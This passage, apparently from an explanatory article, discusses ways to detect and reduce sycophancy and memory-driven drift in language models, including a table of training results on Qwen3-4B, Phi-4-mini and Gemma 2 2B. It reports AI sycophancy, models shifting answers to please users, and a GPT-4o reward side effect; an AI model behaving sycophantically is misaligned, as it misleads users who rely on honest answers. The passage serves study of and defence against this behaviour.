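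The software could also answer each question twice, with and without the user's context, and flag large differences. Jain and colleagues think that models may be able to detect their own sycophancy this way. Every question would need an extra answer and a comparison, and many warnings would be false because context often changes an answer for good reasons. The method would work best for questions where the user's history shouldn't matter, such as whether a medicine is safe to combine with alcohol. Even there, a warning should prompt a second look rather than an automatic correction, since the user may have mentioned liver disease.

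Reminders can bring an agent back to its explicit instructions, but somebody has to know in advance which instructions it might stop following. Monitoring takes computing time and catches only the drift that the monitor can recognise.

Developers can also train a model to be less sensitive to irrelevant memories. Fang and colleagues tried two methods on three small models. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one unaffected by the statement about the user. In reward training, it gets a higher score when its reasoning follows the same sequence of categories as a good reference answer. The table shows the version that reduced drift most in each model, with percentages in the three middle columns.

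| Model and method | Drift | Knowledge | Arithmetic | Instructions followed (strict) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, preferences | 0.242 → 0.204 | 94.2 → 95.2 | 93.9 → 95.0 | 52.9 → 46.8 | 2.50 → 2.79 |
| Phi-4-mini, rewards | 0.249 → 0.215 | 90.9 → 90.9 | 83.4 → 81.1 | 28.7 → 26.1 | 2.88 → 3.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B, rewards | 0.309 → 0.186 | 55.3 → 50.0 | 44.9 → 50.8 | 19.0 → 17.9 | 2.33 → 2.78 |

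All three models became worse at following instructions exactly, while their knowledge and arithmetic improved in some cases and declined in others. Helpfulness scores, given by an AI judge, rose in every case. Human raters were less positive about the reward-trained Phi-4-mini. They found its answers somewhat more helpful than the original model's, but its rate of ignoring the irrelevant statement fell by 15.4 points, although the training was meant to raise it.

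Part of the reduction in drift may come from tidier answers, because the reward training also gave points for laying out the steps in a set format. On Qwen3-4B, training reduced drift by 0.013 to 0.018 with those points, but by only 0.003 to 0.007 without them. The researchers tested no model larger than 4 billion weights because reward training is expensive, so the results for a commercial model could be quite different.

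This kind of training is another deliberate change to the weights, and it could have side effects that nobody thought to test for, as the thumbs-up reward did in GPT-4o.
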